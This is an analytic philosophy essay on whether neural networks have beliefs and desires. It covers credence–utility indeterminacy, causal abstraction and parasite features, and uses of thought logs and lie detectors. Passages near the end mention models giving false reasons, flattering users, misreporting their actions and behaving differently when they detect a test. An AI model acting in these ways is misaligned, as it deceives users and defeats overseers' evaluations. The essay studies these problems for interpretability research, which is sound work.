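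Davidson extended the problem to beliefs. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on what they mean by it and on what they believe. A speaker who calls a whale a fish may be wrong about whales, or may use "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly rational and mostly right, which rules out many strange readings but perhaps not all. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this to Chalmers's thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to log, and the log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

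Lewis's version is closest to the situation with neural networks, because his interpreter already has all the physical facts about Karl. If two readings of Karl still fit, no scan of his brain could decide between them. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, so examining the brain may distinguish some readings that he can't.

### Credence and utility

Choices under uncertainty illustrate this. Suppose a system is indifferent between getting a prize if it rains and getting something worth 5 for certain. One interpreter says the system has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values the prize at 10. Another says its credence is 0.25 and it values the prize at 20.

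0.5 × 10 = 5

0.25 × 20 = 5

The interpreters disagree about both a belief and a desire, but they make the same predictions as long as the system's choices depend only on the product of the belief's strength and the desire's strength.

Other choices seem to show which reading is right. If we offer the system a choice between the prize for certain and something worth 15, it should choose the prize only on the second reading. We could also offer the prize on condition that it *doesn't* rain. This bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the first reading, the same as the bet on rain, but 0.75 × 20 = 15 on the second.

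Both tests assume that the prize is worth the same in any weather, but some prizes, such as an umbrella, are worth more in rain. A defender of the second reading can say that the system values the prize at 20 if it rains and at 6⅔ if it doesn't. The bet on dry weather is then worth 0.75 × 6⅔ = 5, and a guaranteed prize is worth 5 + 5 = 10, as on the first reading.

This trick always works. The expected utility of an option a is

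Σ p(s)u(a, s)

where p(s) is the credence in each possible situation s, and u(a, s) is the utility of a in that situation. We can replace p(s) with any other credences q(s), as long as they are above zero wherever p(s) is, and replace every utility with u(a, s)p(s)/q(s). Each product stays the same, so the system makes the same choices. Giving it evidence about the weather doesn't help, because updating multiplies both sets of credences by the same factors (before rescaling them to add up to 1) and leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

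Choices therefore can't determine a credence without a further assumption, such as that money is worth the same in rain and sunshine. That assumption seems reasonable here. Compared with the first reading, the second has to treat everything the system could win as three times more valuable in the rain than in dry weather, and nothing about the system would explain the difference.

With a neural network, we can also look for separate states for the probability of rain and the value of the prize. If a direction carries the probability of rain, as directions carried credences in the networks trained on hidden Markov models, it should affect weather forecasts as well as bets. Suppose that pushing the activations along it lowers both the model's forecast of rain and the value of every bet on rain, whatever the prize. It would then be hard to deny that the direction carries a credence, and we could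 read its size from the forecasts. But a network trained only to price this one bet might contain a state for the number 5 and none for the probability or the prize. It would value the bet at 5 without a definite credence in rain.

### Truth or expert opinion

A similar question arises about truth probes, because other labels would fit their training sentences almost as well as "true" and "false". *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* suggests "reasonableness", "common-folk knowledge" and "being widely believed by experts" as candidates, but doesn't test them. A test would require statements on which experts are wrong or have no opinion.

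Nobody has an opinion about many arithmetic facts, such as the product of two arbitrary eight-digit numbers, but a capable model may be able to work them out. If a probe trained on ordinary facts separates right products from wrong ones, it isn't tracking anything that experts already believe. Someone who thinks the probe tracks expert opinion could reply that it tracks what experts *would* say if they did the multiplication. In arithmetic, what they would say is so close to the truth that it hardly matters which of the two the probe tracks.

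To test the case where experts are mistaken, we could give a model the raw data from a trial that refutes a textbook claim and ask it to recommend a treatment. A state that tracks truth as the model sees it should follow the data, while a state that tracks expert opinion should follow the textbook. There is already some evidence that models distinguish truth from a group's opinion, because the truth probe discussed earlier lies almost at a right angle to a probe for what people in a past era believed. However, today's experts know about those old mistakes, so a probe for present expert opinion would show the same result.

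### Belief or acceptance

Even when a state's content is clear, it may be unclear which kind of attitude the state corresponds to. A lawyer who doubts that her client is innocent may still take his innocence for granted while she prepares the defence. In Bratman's terms, she accepts it without believing it. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, philosophers distinguish the two by noting that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with the practical stakes. An experimenter should therefore vary the evidence and the stakes separately.

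The test needs some care, because stakes also affect what a believer does. Suppose that a software agent reads in a log that a backup is complete, and has to decide whether to delete the original files. Its credence in the log is 0.95. Deleting the files gains 1 in disk space if the backup exists, and costs 10 if it doesn't:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

If the files are valuable and losing them would cost 1,000, the result is

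0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05

An agent with the same belief in both cases should delete the low-value files and keep the valuable ones, so the change in behaviour is not a sign of acceptance. To tell the two readings apart, we could check whether the 0.95 estimate changes, either by asking the agent to write a status report on the backup or by reading the estimate from its activations. The state is behaving like an acceptance if the estimate drops merely because the files are valuable, and like a belief if it drops only when the log contains an error message.

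Beliefs themselves may also be fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. An estimate that changed between contexts would then not have to be an acceptance. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could keep the wording and topic the same and change only the penalty for a mistake, since which belief a context brings out should depend more on these than on a number in it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes designing a dataset for distinctions like this as a research task in itself.

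### Reading any algorithm into any network

The rival readings so far have been similar, but a result about neural networks suggests that without restrictions they could be arbitrarily different.

Researchers often test whether a network runs a certain algorithm by looking for a causal abstraction, a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables that still holds when those states are changed. If one variable stands for "it is raining", a successful translation identifies a state that seems to carry this content. The translation uses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. They then check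 whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, this test excludes nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
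- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the network and the algorithm can reach the swapped values from actual inputs. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so the map itself can compute what the algorithm would do with it, which is the computation we wanted to attribute to the network. Each output has an activation vector that produces it, so the map can then supply one that gives the algorithm's answer.

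They also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, the swaps gave the predicted output every time, even in models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

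These maps failed on names that weren't in their training data, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalisation should therefore matter when we judge a map. This seems right, since a map that works only for names from its training data resembles a list of answers. But testing generalisation doesn't fully solve the problem, because the maps did generalise to new sentences containing the training names.

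Work on logic and neural networks has the same problem. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) write that without a principled way of representing logic, "all neural networks represent all possible logical knowledge".

### Thousands of readings of six hidden units

Rival readings can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts that do the task on their own.

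One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on but not both. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. A hidden unit that means "at least one input is on" in the first algorithm has no counterpart in the second, so the choice of algorithm affects what the units represent.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and looked for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's variables. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

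When two circuits run the same algorithm in different units, several states do the same job. This redundancy needn't involve any disagreement about content. But the hundreds of interpretations of a *single* circuit are rival readings.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same states for many tasks. But language models are also far larger than these networks, and Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

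### Restricting interpreters to simple maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to ban complicated maps. A linear map, such as a rotation of the activation space, can't look up answers in a long list. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, so they distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can still mislead. For example, no competent model of English follows the false rule that a verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". But a hypothetical model's activations could consist of two numbers. The first records gender, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" instead of "is" if this number is above 0. So "the man" is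 (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), and the model writes "is" after both.

An interpreter now rewrites each vector (g, n) as (g, n − 1.5g), which is linear and loses no information. "The man" becomes (−1, 0.5) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2.5). If we copy only the woman's first coordinate into the man's sentence, we get (1, 0.5). To convert this back, we add 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second, which gives (1, 2). The second number is above 0, so the model writes "are", as the false rule predicts.

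The map has connected a direction that only separates inputs by gender to one that only controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they found one for this rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They also prove that parasites can exist under rotations alone, though the conditions are stricter.

Addition is a less artificial case. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so a person carries one to the tens. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to encode whether to carry the one. Copying its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked well at the best layer. But although the subspace could control the answer, it was hardly necessary for addition, since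 removing all of it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

Removing a state is a useful further check, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Another check is to see where ordinary inputs lie. For real subject-verb agreement, plural subjects already lay in the region of the map where the model writes a plural verb. For the parasites, the inputs formed two groups in a region where the output didn't change, and only an intervention moved them out of it. The Othello directions look good by this standard, because the same direction shows whether a disc is mine or yours, and adding it changes the predicted moves.

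### Counterfactuals and causal structure

Philosophers debated a version of this question long before anyone trained maps on language models. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system runs every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states). For example, we can label the successive states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:10 with the successive states of the automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall was running the word processor Wordstar.

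Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replies that the labels describe only what happened in those ten minutes. A system runs a program only if it would make every transition in the program, including those that never come up. Its states must also have parts that interact in the right way. If a computation has 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, a system has to satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such conditions, and there is no reason to expect a wall to do so.

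This answers Putnam well, but it is a weaker answer to the theorem about neural networks, because swapping values between two runs already tests what the network would do in other circumstances, and the complicated maps pass that test. They rely on the freedom to decide what counts as a part. Chalmers suggests that each part should naturally correspond to a distinct region of the system, though he allows for alternatives. If each region had to be a single neuron, this requirement would exclude the complicated maps, but also any variable that a network encodes along a direction spread over many neurons.

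Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. Researchers found no groups of units that stood for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but they found both variables when they rotated the activations of a layer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a system runs an algorithm depends on the class of maps we allow, and that we should choose that class according to what we want from an explanation.

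Banning rotations would still allow more than one reading. Méloux and colleagues used only groups of neurons, without rotations, and still found both XOR algorithms. Chalmers accepts that a system runs many computations at once and denies only that it runs all of them. He also deliberately leaves content out of his account, so two interpreters could agree on everything a network computes and still disagree about what its states represent.

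### Causal history and mistakes

Many philosophers look at a state's causes as well as its effects to determine its content. We can also consider the history that produced the state, such as the training that gave a network its weights.

A model's training history can settle some disputes about what a state represents, such as the one about black and white discs in Othello. It is less helpful for deciding whether a state represents truth or expert opinion. Language models learn by predicting text, which reflects what people believe as well as what is true, so their training could support either reading and might even favour opinion.

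A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that compares faces and, for one pair, mistakes two different expressions for the same one. We would naturally say that a state meaning "these expressions match" misrepresented that pair. But if the state meant "these expressions match, or it's that particular pair", it would never be wrong, and this reading fits the network's behaviour perfectly, unlike the natural one.

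Geiger and colleagues mention two reasons to prefer the natural reading anyway. It is simpler, and simpler readings may predict better in new cases. The larger system might also treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. For either reason, the best reading is not always the one that fits the states most closely. Requiring a perfect fit is also a serious drawback in a method for finding beliefs, because the method could then never find a false one.

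### Rival readings that make the same predictions

Together, these restrictions exclude most of the absurd readings. If we require maps to be simple and to generalise to new inputs, random networks no longer count as following the rules of English. If we remove the "carry the one" subspace and the sums still come out right, that reading becomes much less convincing. But the restrictions probably leave more than one reading. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a fixed network and a fixed algorithm is not unique.

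Some of the surviving differences are only notational. Davidson compared indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies a formal counterpart: which changes of representation preserve a given causal abstraction. Two maps that differ only by such a change describe the same causal structure. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics as theories that posit different entities but predict the same results. They suggest that someone who wants only to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

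The choice between rival readings doesn't matter if they agree on all predictions, including what happens after interventions, in unfamiliar contexts and after further training. Most of the readings in dispute don't agree to that extent. A probe for truth and a probe for expert opinion will agree on every settled fact but disagree about a new discovery, which is where a user would most want to rely on the probe. Belief and acceptance may look alike until the stakes rise. In such cases the choice of reading matters, and the remedy is to run an experiment that distinguishes them.

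If no possible experiment could separate two readings, reporting one of them as a discovery is misleading. For example, a thought log might record a credence of 0.25 in rain when a credence of 0.5 would fit equally well with different utilities. The network doesn't determine which number is right. The log would be more accurate if it recorded only what the two readings share, such as that the system values the bet at 5. A state with two rival readings also isn't an example of one-to-many correspondence. That would require the network to have both attitudes at once, and nobody thinks the system has credences of both 0.25 and 0.5 in rain.

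## What the choice of view implies for specific beliefs and desires

Even if researchers agreed on which contents a network's states carry, they could still disagree about what the network believes, because theories of belief have different requirements. Imagine two models. The first has a direction that carries exactly the content that Lagos is in Nigeria, and an experimenter can remove it without disturbing anything else. But the model uses this direction only when a question has a certain wording, and when a user wants to fly to Lagos, it suggests airports in Ghana. The second model stores the content in weights that also store thousands of other facts, and nobody can isolate it, but the model answers every question about Lagos correctly and suggests the right airport. On some theories only the first model is a candidate for believing that Lagos is in Nigeria, and on others only the second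 believes it.

### Four theories of belief

Strict representationalism, Fodor's view, requires a separate state for every belief a system stores or uses. A network can therefore have specific beliefs if its states correspond one-to-one with contents and also play the role of beliefs. It has no specific beliefs if one state carries many contents or if each content is spread across many states, which is roughly how Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued about distributed networks. The theory needs a rule about which states to count, but it doesn't supply one. The Othello network has a separate state for each content if we count directions, but not if we count whole activation vectors.

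Other representationalists accept distributed states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from existing theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and get its function from a selection process such as training. They argue that the activation patterns of language models meet all five. They don't say whether each state corresponds to one attitude or several, but none of their conditions limits a state to one content, so a single vector could carry both a belief about e4 and a belief about f5.

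The mapping still matters to this theory in one respect. The beliefs we cite as causes have to be functionally discrete, although they don't each need their own part of the network.

Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that a system has the attitudes that best explain its behaviour, and that its internal workings aren't directly relevant. On this view, the second model believes that Lagos is in Nigeria, however its weights store the fact, and the first model doesn't. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models and argue that some of what a model writes can have meaning only if the model is a genuine speaker.

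*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes the "Whole Hog Thesis" of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe and desire things. They argue directly from what it can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They also deny that internal evidence is either necessary or sufficient for finding mental states. If a module constrained what the brain does without belonging to its circuits of neurons, someone who studied only firing neurons would never discover it, although it would be essential to explaining how the brain works. This is less persuasive for a language model, because researchers have all its weights and activations and could miss such a module only if it were in the software around the model.

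Schwitzgebel's superficialism also gives architecture no role. He argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and on conscious experience. A model that behaves perfectly but experiences nothing might therefore lack beliefs. For such cases he suggests the term "belief*", for belief without any commitment about consciousness, though he expects that people will often forget the asterisk and just say "belief".

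"Potential" behaviour presumably means what a system would do in other situations, not what it would do if its internals were altered. On this reading, two models that would respond identically to every prompt have the same beliefs*, even if one stores a fact in a single neuron and the other stores it across a million weights. Damaging that neuron would make the models behave differently, but this doesn't show that their beliefs* differed before the damage, since different brain injuries would also make two people who had agreed about everything behave differently.

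| Theory | One-to-one | One-to-many | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict representationalism | Specific beliefs, if the states play the right role | No specific beliefs, only one large state | No specific beliefs |
| Representationalism with distributed states | Specific beliefs, if the states play the right role | Specific beliefs, if each content has effects of its own | The same, but harder to establish |
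| Interpretationism | Depends on behaviour | Depends on behaviour | Depends on behaviour |
| Superficialism | Depends on behaviour and experience | Depends on behaviour and experience | Depends on behaviour and experience |

Interpretationists still have an indirect reason to care about the mapping. If a model uses different weights to recall the same fact in different tasks, as some evidence suggests, it might give one location for a landmark when asked but plan a trip as if the landmark were somewhere else. The mapping would explain this inconsistency, which interpretationists would otherwise see only in the model's behaviour.

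Chalmers suspects that disputes about what is really a belief are partly verbal, because several notions are close to the ordinary one. This seems true of the two models, since one has a state with the right content and the other has the right dispositions. A user who wants to reach Lagos should prefer the second model, whichever one we say has the belief.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a model has a belief in the interpretationist's sense, its answers to different questions about the same matter should be consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in three settings on nine models, from a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the first setting, the model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in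 which players have hidden roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result.

Each setting had 500 cases, and the model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes, which the researchers stated in three equivalent ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another said that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that gained 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not. An agent with a credence of 0.15 should say yes to all three, since the bet is worth

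0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5

If the gain is only 2 points, the bet's expected value is 0.15 × 2 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.55, so the agent should say no to it and to the two matching prompts.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. The probability of saying yes to a decision then follows the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case, while z varies from case to case. Because β is always positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α is 2.2 and β is 1, the model says yes half the time when z is 0.1, and 69% of the time when z is 0.2. If α is 6.6 and β is 3, the halfway point is still 0.1, but the model says yes 92% of the time at 0.2. A large β therefore means that the model decides by something close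 to a sharp threshold.

For new cases, the researchers estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then repeated the test in reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, concordance (how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, with 0.5 as chance) was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate for a way of stating the stakes, or a whole setting, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second number alongside z, which could have stood for another belief or disposition, made no detectable difference.

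Weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Their decisions still varied with z, so Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to treat them as having degrees of belief, even though they don't reliably turn these into the right numbers and choices. The framing effects mostly disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of these, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

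This is good evidence of belief for an interpretationist, at least about yes-or-no questions that a model answers in one step. It relies on an assumption about the scale of z, which the researchers tied to the probabilities the models reported. Without such an assumption, choices alone can't separate a credence from a utility. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

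The study doesn't settle whether the correspondence is one-to-one or one-to-many. A single number in the researchers' formula need not correspond to a single state in the network, since sixteen mechanisms, one for each prompt, could produce the same pattern if they all weighted a patient's age and blood pressure in the same way. The results also don't show whether a model could lose one belief and keep the rest, because each case has its own prompt and its own z.

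### The model and the single run

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this text differs between runs on the same question. So a belief could belong to the model, defined by its weights, or to a single run, defined by the weights and the text so far.

Smolin and Wilder compared these possibilities on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. In each setting, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases, then continued each piece five times to get a probability, for a total of 750 answers. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. In a game of Werewolf, for example, the model might focus on a player's odd vote in one run and then give probabilities around 0.6, but focus on her defence in another and give probabilities around 0.3.

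Answers from one run helped predict decisions in another run on the same case, but usually less well than answers from the same run. The belief therefore seems to depend partly on the model and partly on the run. However, neither of these models is among the strongest. Half of the variation may also be a small amount. If all the answers to a case lay between 0.18 and 0.22, for example, the differences between runs would hardly matter.

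Goldstein and Levinstein regard the instability of models' outputs as perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is to treat each session with a model as a separate agent. This also helps answer the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so whatever they store would fail this test. But a model can learn from what a user tells it during a conversation, so a session can have occurrent beliefs even if the weights contain only representations that no evidence will change.

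On this account, it makes little sense to look for a single state that carries a model's belief that a certain player is a werewolf, because the state belongs to one run, and another run of the same weights may have a state with the opposite content. When a model's verdict keeps changing, Chalmers suggests comparing it to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context.

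### What makes a state a desire

Interpretationists usually define belief and desire together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. So an action alone never reveals a desire. Someone who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sunshine and want to return the umbrella to a friend.

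The same content leads to different actions depending on whether a system believes it or aims at it. In an example from Chalmers, an AI system represents that members of a certain group are often denied loans. Suppose the system handles loan applications. It may flag past refusals for review if it believes this content, but it will refuse more applications from the group if the content is its goal. The difference is clearest if the bank begins to approve this group's applications as often as anyone else's. A system with the belief should then give it up, while a system with the goal should start refusing applicants from the group.

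A probe for the content could give the same reading whether the network believes the content or aims at it. If the network uses one pattern for both, erasing that pattern would be a bad way to remove the goal, because the system would also lose the ability to represent that the group is being treated unfairly.

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede describe two sets of criteria for desire. The first comes from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work on language agents and is close to the criteria Goldstein and Levinstein use. The state must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, be able to cause things, and largely fit common-sense generalisations about desire. The main generalisation is the link between desire, belief and action in Stalnaker's definition.

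Cappelen and Dever use a longer list, which they take from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A system that desires something typically

- does what it thinks will bring that thing about,
- feels pleasure when the thing seems to be so and displeasure when it doesn't,
- believes that the thing is good,
- pays attention to reasons in favour of it,
- notices information that bears on it.

The other three criteria are that a system tends to desire what is good, what it needs to survive and reproduce, and pleasure instead of pain. A system has to meet enough of the eight criteria, but not all. A coding agent that is trying to make a program pass its tests clearly meets the first, and it meets the last on the list whenever it picks out the relevant line of an error message. It's unclear whether the agent feels pleasure, and hard to say what it would need to reproduce. None of the criteria concerns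 the number of internal states, so whether the correspondence is one-to-one or one-to-many doesn't affect whether a system meets enough of them.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on desires mixed. Coding agents break a task into steps, test their work and change plans that fail, which is easy to explain by attributing desires to them. But the user sets the goal, and each session starts without memory of the last. An agent's behaviour also reflects its original training, fine-tuning, standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them.

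These different sources could produce a many-to-one pattern. Suppose an agent keeps a file private partly because of its fine-tuning and partly because its instructions mention the file. Two states then underlie what looks like a single goal. Deleting the instructions would weaken the goal without removing it, and one state might lead the agent to treat a summary of the file as private while the other would not.

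Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind behaviour that looks unstable. A model that seems to want to write a good poem one day and to win at chess the next would then have only the desire to please, and its other apparent desires would be like the chess program's "desire" to get its queen out early. We could test this by having the model play someone who has made it obvious that he is much happier when he wins, but who hasn't asked it to lose. If the model wants to please him, it should let him win, whereas a model that wants to win at chess should beat him.

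### What a log, a lie detector and a correction need

The theories disagree about whether the mapping between computational states and propositional attitudes matters to what a model believes. The mapping also matters in different ways depending on what people might want to do with the model's beliefs.

Chalmers illustrates thought logging with a system that plays chess. The log records the system's goal of winning, its judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, its adoption of the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Each entry must specify a kind of attitude, a content, a time, and sometimes a degree. Since a full log might never end, Chalmers suggests limiting it to occurrent attitudes, to the most significant ones, or to those that match a search.

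A log can still be kept when attitudes are jointly encoded. One activation vector in the Othello network would produce 64 entries, one for each square. Interference is more of a problem, because a vector that is the same for no weather as for rain, wind and fog together can't produce a reliable entry. Chalmers also describes two more demanding extensions. *Reason logging* would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, so it would have to distinguish a belief that had an effect from one that was merely present. *Mechanism logging* would identify the internal states responsible for each attitude. If the correspondence is many-to-many, a thousand entries might list mostly the same weights.

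No existing method produces such a log. Causal tracing tests one fact at a time, and the researcher has to choose that fact in advance. Ordinary probes need examples whose truth is already known, and they don't obviously extend to goals. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. The largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, about 100 of which are active at a time, so researchers could log the active ones at every token. But this log would mostly be a list of concepts, and some latents don't stand for concepts. For example, a latent that is active when the model flatters a user may mark a way of behaving, not a thought about flattery. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it often gives false reasons for the answer and leaves out a great deal.

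If content depends partly on the environment, as many philosophers think, the log would also need some facts from outside the network. The same weights and activations would then carry a different belief about "water" on a planet whose rivers contained some other clear liquid. Chalmers thinks log entries could usually avoid this problem with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

Detecting lies requires less than keeping a log, because a lie detector only has to compare what a model asserts with what it believes about that one proposition. A single truth direction for every belief suits this purpose well. But the model must have a belief for the assertion to contradict. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, a test of whether models lie, assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs, and their results make this assumption more plausible for capable models. Differences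 between runs could still cause false alarms. Suppose a model concludes in one run that a player is probably a werewolf and says so, but the detector takes its reading from a fresh run, in which the model gives a probability of 0.3. The detector would report a lie, although the model had stated what it concluded in the first run. To avoid this, the detector has to take its reading from the run in which the model made the assertion.

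Correcting one belief inside the model is the most demanding of the three tasks. An engineer has to change every state that carries the false belief, or the model may go on using another copy of it. This is hard when many states carry the same belief (a many-to-one pattern). She also has to preserve any other beliefs those states carry, which is hard when one state carries several (a one-to-many pattern). Edits to stored facts have run into both problems. She could avoid editing particular states by putting the correction in the prompt or training the model on new documents, but she would then have to run tests to find out which other beliefs had changed.

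### Behaviour first, or internal evidence first

Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal evidence to make the question easier for representationalists, because researchers have full access to a model's internal states but only limited evidence from its behaviour. Friedman and Duede think researchers should start with behaviour. They criticise the common procedure of checking an internal state against a list of features of beliefs, desires or intentions and giving it the matching name. They argue that a state studied in isolation can often be classified in more than one way.

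When Claude plans to end a line with one word, another rhyming word often still affects what it writes. Williams counts this against calling the plan an intention, because an intention involves commitment. But people who have settled on a plan often keep a second one open. Someone who means to take the train may choose a route to the station that passes the bus stop. Friedman and Duede think the second rhyme might be a fallback of this kind. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the model does across many situations in which its first plan fails.

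They draw a parallel from a neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catching prey, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish communicating, while prey produce much narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would never have revealed.

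For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They propose varying the weights and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools the model can use, and how much of the conversation it retains. By this standard, even Smolin and Wilder tested only a small part of the range, because they varied the subject and the framing but gave the models no tools and only one decision at a time. Friedman and Duede don't reject research on models' internals, but they expect it to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

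One objection is that behaviour can mislead. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models often misreport what they are doing and may act differently when they detect an observer. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues more generally that passing a psychological test is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a child. We can infer that the child understands the task partly because we know that her brain resembles an adult's, and we have no such background knowledge about the model. The model might be a mimic, and to rule that out we need to know how it produces its answers.

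Grzankowski compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof but was actually reading cues from the people around him. Investigators discovered this by putting blinders on him and changing the questioner, not by looking inside him. They found that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer. Since his behaviour across contexts exposed the trick, the case supports Friedman and Duede at least as much as it supports Grzankowski. Grzankowski's other example, John Searle's Chinese room, is harder for them. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a box and uses a huge set of tables to write perfect replies to Chinese messages. If the tables are good enough, no change of question will reveal that the person is using them, so somebody has to look inside the box to find out.

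A model that recognises tests would be hard to catch by either method. Clever Hans didn't know he was being tested, but if a model detects that it is being tested, every behavioural test shows only how it behaves in tests, and adding more contexts won't help. Researchers could look for a state that represents the situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. But to find that state, they would first need examples of situations the model treats as tests, and they could get those only from its behaviour.

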